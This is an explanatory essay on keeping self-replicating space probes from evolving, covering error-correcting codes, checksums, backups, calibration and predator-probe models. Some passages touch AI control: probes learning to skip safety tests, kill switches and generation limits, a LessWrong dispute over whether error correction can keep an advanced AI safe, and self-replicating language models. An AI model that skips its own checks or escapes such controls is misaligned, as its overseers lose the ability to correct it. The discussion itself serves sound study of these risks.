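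Engineers can also put one code inside another. An international standard for spacecraft wraps a Reed–Solomon code in a convolutional code, which mixes each bit of data with the few before it. The receiver decodes the convolutional code first, removing most of the scattered errors. The remaining errors tend to come in bursts, which the Reed–Solomon code can repair. Ellery and Eiben point out that engineers can nest codes repeatedly to reach any chosen error rate, though this takes more memory. They also cite a result that the resources needed grow only linearly as the error rate falls exponentially. By that rule, going from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹⁵ takes about as many extra resources as going from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹².

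Error correction can protect a probe's plans only if errors are rare enough. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (2026), a personal blog essay that applies this point to von Neumann probes, notes that several theories of reliability contain the same kind of threshold. Below a critical error rate, repeated correction removes errors faster than they build up, but above that rate no amount of redundancy is enough.

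The Reed–Solomon code has such a limit, since it cannot repair a block with more than 16 wrong symbols. Suppose radiation gives each stored symbol a 0.1 per cent chance of being corrupted each year. If the probe never corrects its master during a 50-year flight, about one block in eight will be beyond repair. If it reads, corrects and rewrites the master once a year, the chance of losing even one block of a 10¹²-bit file during the flight is less than one in 100 trillion. These figures assume that errors are independent and that the corrector works.

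A checksum detects errors but doesn't repair them. In the scheme Freitas and Merkle describe, it acts as an activation key. The machine computes the checksum from the plans before building anything, and if the result is wrong, it stops construction, marks itself for disposal or destroys itself. They compare this to *Tetrahymena*, a ciliate that can recognise and delete foreign genes from the nucleus it uses for daily life. A probe with an undamaged master can instead discard the bad copy and make another.

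The probe has to compare each copy's checksum with a value fixed when the makers wrote the original design. If the copier calculated a new reference value from each copy, copies with errors would pass the check.

Ellery and Eiben propose combining five copies of the plans, modelled on the Space Shuttle's five computers, with layers of error-correcting codes. They report that space systems routinely achieve an error rate of 10⁻⁹ per bit and call 10⁻¹⁵ desirable. At the lower rate, the chance that any of a million machines had an error in a given bit would be about one in a billion. Their scheme also has two "kill switches". The machines would need salt from Earth and metals from a central supply on the Moon, so people could stop replication by withholding either. Interstellar probes could not have these switches, because they would have to find all their materials where they landed.

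Even with all this, Ellery and Eiben conclude that some evolutionary divergence appears inevitable, and that codes would slow it but not stop it. Ellery sounds more confident in his 2025 paper, where he writes that layered codes and a limit on the number of generations can prevent the mutations that lead to divergence. For the codes, he cites the more cautious 2019 paper. The two statements are easier to reconcile if "prevent" means making an error very unlikely during a limited mission, in which case the size of the mission matters a great deal.

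### A chain of 10,000 copies

Take a probe with plans of 10¹² bits, about 160 times as much information as one set of human chromosomes. Its copier makes uncorrected errors at Ellery and Eiben's desirable rate of 10⁻¹⁵ per bit. Measured per unit of information copied, this is millions of times more accurate than human inheritance. The expected number of errors in one copy is

10¹² × 10⁻¹⁵ = 0.001

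so one copy in a thousand has an error. The probes spread across 50,000 light years in hops of 5 light years, which Ellery's editorial *The prospect of von neumann probes* (2022) gives as the average distance to the nearest star. That takes 10,000 hops, with one act of copying at each.

| Source of the plans | Expected errors after 10,000 hops | Inherited? |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's working plans | 10 | Yes |
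| Single master at home | 0.001 | No |
| Sealed master in every probe, unchecked | 10 | Yes |
| Sealed master in every probe, with a 256-bit checksum | Almost none | Only if the check misses them |

Under serial copying, only about one probe in 22,000 at the far end of the chain would still have the original plans. The figure of 10 includes only copying errors, so damage to the working plans during 500,000 years of flight would add to it.

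With a single master at home, each probe has a 0.1 per cent chance of an error, however far away it is. A galaxy of 10¹¹ probes would therefore contain about 10⁸ altered sets of plans, and some of those probes might malfunction badly. But their successors would get fresh plans from the master, so each error would end with the probe that received it, as a somatic mutation ends with the body. Selection could not build on these errors over generations.

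An unchecked sealed master does no better than serial copying on this measure, so it needs the check as well as the seal.

A 256-bit checksum has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. If it is well designed, an accidental change to the plans has about one chance in 10⁷⁷ of leaving the checksum the same. Among 10¹¹ copies, about 10⁸ would contain errors, and the chance that the checksum would miss any of them is about 10⁻⁶⁹. The probes would have to repeat one copy in a thousand, which would add almost nothing to their work. In practice, the checking device would be far more likely to fail than a faulty copy would be to have the right checksum.

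The result also depends heavily on the error rate. At the routine rate of 10⁻⁹, every copy would have about 1,000 errors and a serial chain would accumulate ten million. A checksum alone would then prevent the probe from ever reproducing, because practically every copy would fail it. Error-correcting codes have to make errors rare before a checksum is useful for catching the few that remain.

Limiting the number of generations also reduces copying errors. Human cells in culture normally divide only a limited number of times, known as the Hayflick limit, partly because the ends of their chromosomes get shorter at each division. Ellery proposes a similar limit for probes, using a mechanical counter that would degrade a probe's memory once its line had reached a set number of copies. In his editorial, he suggests that probes could colonise the galaxy in 24 generations, and a chain of 24 copies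 would have only 0.024 expected errors in this example. In hops of 5 light years, however, 24 generations would cover just 120 light years. To cross 50,000 light years, each hop would have to average about 2,100, and at a tenth of the speed of light the master would spend 21,000 years in flight each time, leaving more time for damage. Some cancers get around the Hayflick limit, as Ellery notes in the editorial, so the counter would need protection too.

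### How many backups a lasting store needs

A collision, a fire or a war at home can also destroy a master. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, worked out how many copies something needs to have a chance of lasting for ever.

They suppose that each copy has a probability µ of being destroyed in a given period, independently of the others, and that a surviving copy quickly replaces any that are lost. With N copies, the chance of losing all of them in the same period is µ^N. If N(t) is the number of copies in period t, the probability of surviving for ever is

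P = (1 − µ^N(1)) × (1 − µ^N(2)) × (1 − µ^N(3)) × …

If the number of copies stays the same, every factor is the same number below 1, and the product shrinks to zero. Any fixed number of backups therefore fails eventually. If the number grows fast enough, the factors approach 1 so quickly that the product stays above zero. Sandberg and Armstrong showed that logarithmic growth is enough:

N(t) = logₐ(t), with 1 < a < 1/µ

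Logarithmic growth is very slow. For example, suppose each copy has a 10 per cent chance of being destroyed per century, and the logarithm's base, a, is 5. An archive that always had five copies would have a 63 per cent chance of losing them all within 100,000 centuries. One that started with five and added log₅(t), rounded up, would have 14 copies after a million centuries, and its chance of ever losing them all would be no more than about three in 100,000.

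An expanding fleet with a master in every probe would easily exceed this rate of growth, but it would have more trouble meeting the assumption that replacement is quick. A probe that lost its master would first have to notice the loss. If it then requested a copy from a neighbour 5 light years away, it would wait at least ten years for the copy to arrive.

Copies can also share a danger. If a spacecraft carrying five masters hits a rock, all five could be lost together. Sandberg and Armstrong found that partly shared risks often require only modestly more copies, but extra copies don't protect against a risk that affects all of them. One such risk is a fault in the system that finds and replaces lost copies. They suggest using several independent replacement systems, whose number would also grow logarithmically. In practice, they expect shared risks to be the main danger once there are enough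 copies that independent failures are very unlikely to destroy them all at once.

In their model, a copy is either intact or lost, but a master can also survive in an altered form and be used to make replacements. A checksum lets the system treat an altered copy as a lost one. Without it, a growing number of backups would protect the plans from loss but not from alteration.

### Plans that fail when altered

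Another safeguard is what engineers call a brittle design, in which any change to the plans leaves a probe unable to reproduce and so unable to pass the change on. This works even when an error has escaped every check. Tipler's stillborn mutants could result from either a brittle design or a checksum, but a brittle design needs no separate device to detect the error.

Living things, by contrast, tolerate many small changes to their DNA, because each species descends from a long series of ancestors that differed by small mutations and still worked. Freitas and Merkle quote the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's observation that human designers make large leaps between designs and produce precise patterns that break easily. A random error in such a design is unlikely to produce another that works, let alone a better one. Drexler made a similar point about machines that would build copies of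 themselves from molecules. He thought designing one that could evolve would be a separate and difficult goal.

The way the plans are written can also affect whether probes evolve. Von Neumann, who wanted his machines to evolve, preferred plans that describe the steps for building a machine over plans that describe its parts and how they fit together. Freitas and Merkle compare the first kind to a recipe and the second to a blueprint. An error early in a recipe can transform the whole product, while one near the end may only adjust a detail, so selection can act on both large and small changes. They infer that blueprints would make evolution less likely. Freitas and Merkle would also drop von Neumann's requirement that the machine be able to build anything describable, since a probe only needs to build probes.

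Some experimental evidence supports the idea that replication need not lead to evolution. Ellery and Eiben cite work by LaBar and colleagues with Avida, software in which small programs copy themselves and mutate. Some of these programs could not evolve because every possible mutation stopped them from copying themselves. But the programs are tiny, and nobody can test every possible change to a probe's 10¹²-bit plans.

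A complete probe would also contain many details that do not affect reproduction, such as the colour balance of its camera. If 99.9 per cent of errors were fatal, the 10⁸ altered copies in the example would still include 100,000 probes that could reproduce and, under serial copying, pass on their errors. Designers could reduce the number of survivors by encrypting the plans so that one wrong bit scrambled a large part of the file. This way of storing the plans would make the probe brittle regardless of what they described.

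A brittle design also loses more successors when copying is poor. At an average of 0.001 errors per copy, a perfectly brittle design loses one successor in a thousand. At an average of one error per copy, only 37 per cent of successors would work. A probe that built two would leave 0.74 working successors on average, and the line would die out. Axel Kowald's paper *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* uses a breakdown through accumulated errors to explain why no probes have reached us.

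Brittleness also conflicts with ordinary reliability. A probe on a long mission needs spare parts and ways to work around failures, but these can let a probe with faulty plans reproduce, as spare copies of genes did for the cloned mice. Designers would want a machine that tolerates broken parts but rejects altered plans, so they would need a direct check on the plans instead of relying on altered plans to break the machine.

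### Controllers that do not learn

A probe's behaviour can change without any copying error if the probe learns. If a probe discovers that skipping a safety test speeds up construction and passes its memory to its successors, they will skip the test too, and the fastest builders will leave the most descendants. Freitas and Merkle therefore see a danger in replicators that learn from more sources, pass more versatile memories to their offspring or exchange plans with other kinds of machine.

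Ellery and Eiben would prevent their machines from learning at all. They would control them with artificial neural networks, circuits whose behaviour depends on the strengths, or weights, of the connections between simple units. Engineers would train each network beforehand and build the finished weights into the hardware. In a small demonstration they report, a pre-trained circuit of two artificial neurons steered a desktop robot around obstacles. Their machines could also receive messages but not send them to one another, so they could not pool their computing power. This rule would stop an interstellar probe from passing a harmful shortcut to another, but it would also stop a probe from requesting a replacement master design from its neighbour.

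A designer can keep learning from being inherited without fixing a probe's weights. The probe could learn during its life as long as its successors started again from the master design, just as children do not inherit their parents' language through DNA. It would need to keep its memory apart from the plans and avoid teaching its successors. Fixed weights also keep an individual probe's behaviour predictable, which would matter if it could do serious harm before it wore out.

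The disadvantage of fixed plans is that a probe will meet conditions its makers did not foresee. Wiley imagines probes at least as intelligent as people, able to examine their own workings and recognise a dangerously abnormal successor. Such a probe could catch faults that a checksum cannot, but it would probably have to learn, and it might find reasons to change the plans itself. Ellery agrees that probes will need artificial intelligence to function, and wants constraints on what that intelligence can do. Ellery and Eiben doubt that anyone could fully control a replicator that learns or evolves, and they warn that partial control is more dangerous than none because it creates an illusion of control.

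Ellery and Eiben acknowledge that even networks with fixed weights need fine-tuning, because no two printed analogue circuits are exactly alike. A parent probe would have to do that tuning with its own instruments. If those instruments were slightly inaccurate, the successor's settings would be wrong too, even if the plans were perfect.

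## Faults that pass from machine to machine while the plans stay intact

A probe with perfect plans can still build a faulty successor, because it builds with its own arms, furnaces and gauges. Suppose a joint in its robot arm is slightly out of line and makes the arm drill every hole a little too far to the left. If the arm drills the holes for a new arm's joint, the new arm may be out of line as well. Freitas and Merkle quote the nanotechnology researcher Chris Phoenix, who warned that an arm with a construction error might build arms with the same error "even with an unchanged blueprint".

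In machinery-borne inheritance, a fault passes from one constructor to the next while the stored plans stay the same. This is the main objection to relying on a master design. A checksum cannot detect the fault, because every copy of the plans is correct.

Most faults would not spread like this. A scratch on the arm's casing has no effect on what the arm builds, and an arm that shakes violently will probably build nothing that works. To be inherited, a fault has to produce the same fault in the new machine and leave that machine able to build. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Freitas and Merkle also quote, imagines a defect in a lever arm that does not break the arm but appears in every lever arm made with its help. He compares such faults to prions, misfolded proteins that make normal molecules of the same protein misfold too, so the wrong shape spreads without any change in the DNA.

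### Error catastrophe in ribosomes and probes

Biologists worried about a similar problem in cells long before anyone considered it in probes. Ribosomes, which make a cell's proteins, are partly made of protein. In 1963 the chemist Leslie Orgel suggested that a ribosome that makes mistakes could produce faulty parts for new ribosomes, which would then make more mistakes. Within a few generations, the cell might no longer be able to make working proteins. This runaway process is called an error catastrophe.

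Mathematical models from the 1970s showed that there is another possible outcome. In a simplified version, if the ribosomes of one generation have an error rate x, those of the next have an error rate

a + bx

where a is the rate that perfect ribosomes would still produce and b is the strength of the feedback from old errors to new ones. If b is less than 1, the error rate settles at a/(1 − b). With a = 0.0001 and b = 0.5, for example, it settles at 0.0002. If b is 1 or more, it keeps rising until the cell fails. Healthy cells are normally on the safe side of this threshold.

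Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, suggested that a line of self-replicating probes wears out over many generations, before it can get far from home. He thought Ceres, the largest object in the asteroid belt, was a likely place for a visiting probe to mine, but NASA's Dawn spacecraft found no sign of one there.

His model gives each probe a functional status S, which starts at 1 and falls by the same proportion in every generation:

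S(n) = qⁿ

Here n is the number of generations and q is the share of function that each probe passes on. A worse probe takes longer to build its successor. The building time in years is

T(n) = k / (S(n) − S_d)

where k sets the overall speed and S_d is the status at which building stops altogether. Kowald chose q = 0.95, S_d = 0.1 and k = 425, which makes the first building time 500 years. He also assumed that stars are 5 light years apart and that a probe takes 500 years to cross each gap.

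| Distance from home | Years to reach it with inherited faults | Years without them |
|---|---|---|
| 15 light years | 3,100 | 3,000 |
| 50 light years | 11,600 | 10,000 |
| 100 light years | 29,000 | 20,000 |
| 200 light years | 143,000 | 40,000 |
| 225 light years | Never | 45,000 |

After 45 generations the status falls just below 0.1 and the expansion stops, at 225 light years. (The first two rows of the table follow from Kowald's formulas, and he gives the others himself.)

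The limit depends heavily on q. If the probes lost 1 per cent per generation instead of 5, they could continue for 229 generations, or about 1,150 light years. To complete the 10,000 hops of the earlier example, they could lose no more than about 0.023 per cent each time. But any loss eventually stops the probes, because the formula has no term for repair and so leaves out the stable outcome that cells achieve. Kowald acknowledges this and calls the formula a toy model, meant to illustrate an error catastrophe. His case that real probes would suffer one depends on a separate argument about what their builders would want.

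### Would builders accept such a probe?

Kowald starts with the builders' lifespans. The longest-lived animals reach roughly 100 to 200 years, and he estimates that people who had abolished ageing would still die of accidents or disease after about 1,000. A probe would take 40,000 years to reach a star 200 light years away, even if nothing went wrong. The nearest stars would also matter most for defence, and each new system would add less to science than the one before. He concludes that people would pay for probes to explore their neighbourhood, but not for ones that could reproduce for ever.

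Kowald then argues that greater accuracy takes more time. A very careless constructor never finishes a working probe, while a very careful one spends years on inspections and discards many parts. Building is fastest at an accuracy between these extremes, which he places below the level needed to avoid an error catastrophe, so impatient builders would choose a probe whose line eventually fails.

His own figures allow a rough test of this. For builders who care only about the first three hops, inherited faults add about 90 years. Careless methods would be worth using if they saved more than about 30 years per probe, which seems plausible when each takes 500 years to build. But over 100 light years, the faults add 9,000 years, or about 450 for each of the 20 probes in the line. A more accurate probe could take 950 years to build and the line would still cover that distance just as soon. So the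 argument works for builders who look ahead a few thousand years, but it is much weaker for those with slightly more ambitious plans.

Kowald also has no evidence for where he puts the fastest building time. He drew the curve without measurements, to show its general shape, and he accepts that inaccurate machines slow building. If that effect is strong, the fastest probe could be accurate enough to avoid the catastrophe.

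The economic argument also has to hold for every civilisation and every group within it. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, makes this objection to Sagan and Newman's claim that prudent civilisations would not build probes. He points out that civilisations are not united and that a few people with advanced technology could launch a fleet on their own. A few people who wanted a lasting probe would likewise be an exception to Kowald's rule, and Kowald agrees that such a probe is possible. The argument may help to explain why we see no probes, but it doesn't show that builders who want to prevent inherited faults will fail.

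### Measuring against a standard

In his 2025 paper, Ellery gives two replies to Kowald. The first is that error-correcting codes and a limit on the number of generations would prevent an error catastrophe. The codes cannot do this, since the faults Kowald describes build up "without a single bit being changed". A limit on generations would help, but only by ending the line before the faults became serious. Ellery's second reply, that each generation can use precise measurement and calibration to keep its manufacturing accurate, addresses these faults more directly.

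Suppose every act of building adds a deviation e to the length of a part, and calibration removes a share c of whatever deviation the constructor inherited. If xₙ is the deviation in generation n, the next generation has

xₙ₊₁ = (1 − c)xₙ + e

The deviation stops growing when calibration removes as much as building adds, which happens at

x = e/c

With e = 0.05 mm and c = 0.5, it settles at 0.10 mm.

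| Generation | No calibration | c = 0.1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 mm | 0.05 mm | 0.05 mm |
| 3 | 0.15 mm | 0.14 mm | 0.09 mm |
| 10 | 0.50 mm | 0.33 mm | 0.10 mm |
| 100 | 5.00 mm | 0.50 mm | 0.10 mm |

Even poor calibration therefore puts a limit on the deviation. The first column assumes that every error is in the same direction. If the errors were random, many would cancel out and the typical deviation after 100 generations would be 0.5 mm, but the deviation would still have no upper limit.

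Calibration can fail if machines magnify the faults they inherit. If a constructor that is 0.10 mm out would build one that is 0.15 mm out, calibration has to remove at least a third of the deviation to stop it growing. The same kind of threshold applies to ribosomes. The level at which the deviation settles also matters, because an error of 0.10 mm might be harmless in a frame but ruin a bearing.

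Freitas and Merkle describe a classification by Pavel Luksha that fits this difference. In "near replication of a parent", each copy resembles the one before it, and small differences can add up. In "near replication of an ancestor", each copy stays close to the original. A protected master keeps the plans close to the original, but calibration has to do this for the machinery.

Chiara Marletto's *Constructor Theory of Life* (2014) gives a more general reason why faults in machinery need not build up. She asks what the laws of physics allow a self-reproducing object to do, and divides such an object into a recipe and the "vehicle" that the recipe describes. She argues that construction errors do not propagate because the new vehicle is built from the recipe, not copied from the old vehicle, so a probe with a dented hull does not pass on the dent. *Tests of constructor theory* (2026) describes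 her related result that a complex object can reproduce accurately only if it has a recipe it can copy with high fidelity, unless the laws of physics already contain its design.

Phoenix's arm is a harder case because the arm carries out the recipe. Marletto's theory allows for this by including checks on the separate steps of the recipe. She concludes that physics permits self-reproduction to any desired accuracy, but the designer still has to provide checks that work.

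### Where the standard comes from

Checking a part requires a reference to compare it with, such as a gauge. If each probe copies its own gauges for its successor, copying errors can build up in the gauges too, and a probe could pass every test even though its line had drifted from the master design.

Protecting a master gauge does not completely solve the problem. Until 2019 the world's standard of mass was a metal cylinder in a vault near Paris. When metrologists compared it with its official copies after about a century, they found that many had diverged from it, typically by about 50 millionths of a gram. Nobody could tell how much of the change was in the copies and how much was in the cylinder, because the cylinder defined the kilogram. Metrologists eventually replaced the cylinder with a definition based on a constant of nature.

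The plans for a probe could use constants in the same way. Atoms of a given kind emit light of the same wavelengths everywhere, so the plans can define a length that any probe could recreate at its destination. The parent still has to build the instrument that measures the light, and may build it badly. The plans could therefore include the ratio between wavelengths emitted by two kinds of atom. An instrument that measured a different ratio would be faulty, but one that overestimated both wavelengths by the same proportion would pass.

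Some standards can be made without a reference. Machinists can make flat plates by rubbing three of them against each other in pairs and scraping away the high spots. All three can fit each other only if they are flat, whereas two can also fit perfectly when one is hollow and the other domed. The finished plates can be much flatter than the tools that cut them, so a constructor does not always have to pass on its own inaccuracy, although no single method of this kind works for every part of a probe.

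### The tolerance dispute on Centauri Dreams

In July 2026 the metallurgist Peter Marinko started a dispute about these practical difficulties on the Centauri Dreams website. In *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, Marinko (2026) pointed out that NASA's 1980 study expected a factory to make only about 90 to 96 per cent of its own parts. The rest, which engineers call "vitamins", would come from home. They include precision bearings and sensors, which a probe would need to build and measure accurately. He added that the repair systems would age along with everything else during a voyage of tens of thousands of years.

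Several readers replied that living things already copy themselves completely. In a second article, *What the Comments Taught Me* (2026), Marinko answered that cells can do so because they do not have to meet a specification. A cell makes no bearings accurate to a thousandth of a millimetre and needs no reference gauges. Life tolerates many errors, most offspring die, and selection keeps the ones that work. A probe has to build a particular machine within a reasonable time. If its makers relaxed that requirement enough for life's method to work, he wrote, they would have seeded a biosphere and could no longer predict what it would become.

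This is a strong argument against using life as proof that accurate probes are possible, but it makes the choice sound starker than it is. Cells control quality in places, and ribosomes keep their errors at a stable level without selection among whole organisms. Machines can also use parts that correct small errors of placement. Toy building bricks, for example, snap into line even if a child's hand is unsteady, though someone still has to make the bricks accurately. Computer memory similarly restores a weak charge to a clean 0 or 1.

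One reader, Randy Chung, suggested that a probe could start with simple tools and use them to make better ones, as people did in moving from stone to bronze to steel. A factory that grew by 1 per cent a day would double in about 70 days. Marinko agreed that tools can be improved this way, but replied that people had a whole planet's ores, water and air to work with, and that a factory able to copy 99 per cent of itself still stops when it runs out of the last 1 per cent.

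Another reader, Alex Tolley, proposed a mother ship that would travel from star to star and build probes that could not reproduce. Marinko noted that the number of copies such a ship could make would equal its stock of vitamins divided by the amount each copy needs. Bringing gauges from home would also limit machinery-borne inheritance, because the probes would not make their own gauges and so could not pass on faults in making them. The cloned mice had a similar advantage, because each generation began in a fresh egg. But 1,000 sets of gauges would supply only 1,000 probes, and a fleet that doubled every generation would use them up in about ten.

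### When the checker fails

Even a perfect standard is useless if the device that applies it is broken. In the earlier example, a galaxy of 10¹¹ probes produced 10⁸ altered copies of the plans, and a checksum caught practically all of them. Suppose the checker is dead in one probe per million and approves everything. The number of altered copies that pass is then

10⁸ × 10⁻⁶ = 100

A second checker that fails just as often, and independently of the first, reduces this to

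10⁸ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 0.0001

so the whole galaxy would probably never have a single altered copy that passed both.

The second result holds only if the two checkers fail independently. If the same burst of radiation can disable both, or both contain the same badly made part, they will sometimes fail together. Suppose this happens in one failure out of ten. Both checkers will then have failed in one probe per ten million, and ten altered copies will pass, 100,000 times as many as before. Adding a third checker of the same type might make little difference.

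Faults inherited through the machinery could disable both checkers at once, because the same constructor builds both and one faulty tool could spoil them. A dead checker might also lead to more dead checkers if a probe uses its own checker to test the one it builds. At one new failure per million probes, about 1 per cent of lines would have a dead checker after 10,000 generations. By then, one altered copy in 100 would pass instead of one in a million.

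Designers could reduce these risks by building the checkers from different parts, with different tools. They could also have the probe damage a set of plans on purpose and regularly test whether each checker rejects them. If a checker approved the damaged plans, the probe could stop reproducing until it had built a replacement.

Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, shows how a safeguard can introduce a new fault. His generation limit imitates telomeres, the shrinking ends of chromosomes. Each probe would have a tail of blank memory cells and would physically remove one before making a successor with the same shortened tail. The line would end when no cells were left. With two successors per generation, 13 generations would produce about 1.5 million machines.

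The probe needs a second counter to build exactly two successors each time. If this counter jams, the probe could go on building without limit, which Ellery compares to cancer. As a backup, he suggests a computer virus in the probe's memory that would activate at the start of a third successor and cripple its control system. The virus would need a working trigger, which is one more device that can fail. The comparison with animals is only partly reassuring, because germ cells rebuild their telomeres and so escape the limit on division that applies to most of the body's cells.

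### Reliable systems from unreliable parts

In lectures in 1952, von Neumann showed how to build a reliable system from unreliable parts. This addressed a version of the problem that every checker can fail, which might seem to mean that each one needs another to watch it, without end.

One of his methods was to do each calculation three times and take a majority vote, using a voting device that can also make mistakes. If each input is wrong with probability p and the voting device errs with probability ε, the result is wrong with probability

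p′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³)

The expression 3p² − 2p³ is the chance that at least two of the three inputs are wrong. With p = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, one vote reduces the error rate from 5 per cent to about 1.7 per cent. Further rounds of voting bring it down to about 1.03 per cent, but it cannot fall below 1 per cent because the last voting device errs 1 per cent of the time. If the voting devices err more than one time in six, repeated voting eventually makes the result no better than a coin toss.

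Von Neumann avoided relying on a single final device by using a bundle of many lines for each signal. The system works as long as most lines in the bundle are right, so a few bad voting devices do no harm. If the parts are good enough, a large enough bundle can make the chance of failure as small as the designer wants. A probe therefore does not need a perfect final checker. However, his calculation assumes that parts fail independently, and a fault in the tool that made them all would break that assumption.

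It also matters whether the machine corrects its own errors. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) discusses this for cellular automata, grids of squares that change according to a fixed rule. Von Neumann designed one of his self-reproducing machines for such a grid. If the rule sometimes fails, one could put the machine in a grid that corrects errors. That would protect everything in the grid, but would not show that the machine itself could cope with errors. A probe's surroundings would not correct faults such as a bent arm.

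### A dispute about the limits of error correction

A related dispute on the internet forum LessWrong concerns probes that learn. The researcher Carl Shulman had argued that error-correcting codes and comparisons between stored copies would make mutation far rarer in probes than in living things. He also thought the makers could add instructions for the distant future, which might take up only a billionth of the probe's memory.

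Remmelt, another forum member, objected that a probe able to adapt to new places would write new code for itself, and that comparing this code with the original could not show whether it was safe. Shulman replied that this overstated his claim. He wrote that codes allow the same program to survive for a very long time and to judge later changes, but do not cover every change that could come from learning.

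Remmelt answered that designs that could change their own code would multiply faster than rigid ones, so a single group that launched a flexible probe could defeat everyone else's precautions. His collaborator Forrest added that a small instruction might have no effect on a much larger system that had long pursued other goals. They concluded that no error correction could keep an advanced artificial intelligence safe in the long term.

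Shulman's limited claim is the better supported of the two. Engineers know how to preserve a file, and a preserved program could reject many harmful changes. Remmelt and Forrest treat every method of control as a form of error correction and argue that all error correction has limits, but a limit does not by itself make failure certain. Their objection still identifies a real gap, because the preserved program can evaluate changes only through its sensors. If the parent probe built those sensors badly, an intact program may accept a bad change.

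### When a fault leads to decay and when it leads to evolution

Kowald's probes decay, getting worse in every generation until they stop. Evolution requires a fault that remains stable enough for successors to inherit and that affects how many successors its carriers leave.

Suppose a faulty probe builds w successors for every one that a sound probe builds, and checks remove the fault from a share r of them. The fault becomes more common only if

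w(1 − r) > 1

A fault that slows a probe's reproduction becomes rarer even without checks. A fault that speeds up reproduction by 5 per cent will spread if nothing corrects it, but checks that remove it from 5 per cent of successors are enough to stop it. A fault that speeds up building by disabling the check is more dangerous, because nothing then removes it and even a tiny advantage lets it spread.

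Evolution through faults passed between machines might not go very far. Freitas and Merkle cite the biologist Eörs Szathmáry, who points out that some chemical systems multiply without any heritable variants, whereas animal breeders can choose among a vast number. A misaligned arm is probably closer to the first case. It may be misaligned in a few stable ways, but it cannot store long sequences of changes as DNA can. Selection would soon run out of new variants, although the first one might already be harmful.

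Software can avoid the problem because it does not build the computer it runs on. According to *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), a language model (an AI system that generates text) can set its own mutation rate to zero, as some populations in the study did. Its descendants are then perfect copies and stop evolving. But copying a model by using it to train another loses much of its knowledge. A probe also has to reproduce its hardware, so copying its files perfectly would not be enough.

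The most discussed harmful variant is a predator, a probe that takes other probes apart for materials. A predator could arise without any change to the plans. For example, if a parent uses its own faulty sensors to calibrate its successor's, both might fail to recognise other probes as their own kind.

Forgan modelled predator probes with the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for animals such as foxes and rabbits. Predators multiply when prey are common and starve when prey are rare. He applied the equations to a network of 500 stars, with predators and prey travelling between neighbouring stars. Depending on the settings, the two populations either rose and fell together for millions of years or settled at steady numbers. In his basic case for a single star, the prey settled at about 1,000 probes, though the star could support 20,000. Predators therefore removed most of the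 original probes but left far too many to explain why we have seen none.

Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, pointed out that a predator probe could also mine asteroids. A fox starves without rabbits, but a mutant probe would still have its ancestors' ability to use ordinary materials. Their equations for the number of original probes, x, and predators, y, are

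dx/dt = αx − βxy − Bx

dy/dt = δxy − γy + Ay + Bx

The originals multiply at rate α, lose probes to predators at a rate set by β, and turn into predators at rate B. The predators multiply by eating originals, at a rate set by δ, and by mining, at rate A. They break down at rate γ. If A is greater than γ, the predators can grow in number without any prey. In the researchers' example, which starts with 300 probes of each kind, the originals soon die out and the predators keep multiplying almost as fast as the originals would have. The same happens if the mutation occurs only once.

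This is evolution, because a type with an inherited change has replaced the original. If A is 0 and the predators depend entirely on the originals, the two types can coexist, as in Forgan's model. But both models assume that predators exist and breed true, and neither estimates how likely such a fault is or how often calibration would remove it.

Nicholson and Forgan (2013), in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, doubted that predators would have much effect on an expanding fleet of probes. They agreed with Wiley that predators could hardly catch the fleet, though probes that stayed behind in explored systems would be easier targets. They were less convinced by his comparison between probes and dividing cells, because a single probe has many parts as complex as a cell, along with complicated software. Even so, they thought the risk of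 mutation would not stop every civilisation from building probes. Their simulation of the expansion assumed perfect copying, so it could not test any of these claims.

Chen and colleagues also considered a kill code, which would shut down a probe that had changed too much to recognise the originals as its own kind. They advised against it because linking recognition to the ability to gather materials might let one fault damage both, producing predators that could live only on the originals. They preferred to keep the two systems separate so that any predators would be more likely to mine for themselves and continue the expansion. That advice makes sense only if the goal is to maximise the number of probes. For makers who want the probes to keep their original design, a mutant that can live without prey is the worse result, and a kill code that sometimes fails may still be better than none.
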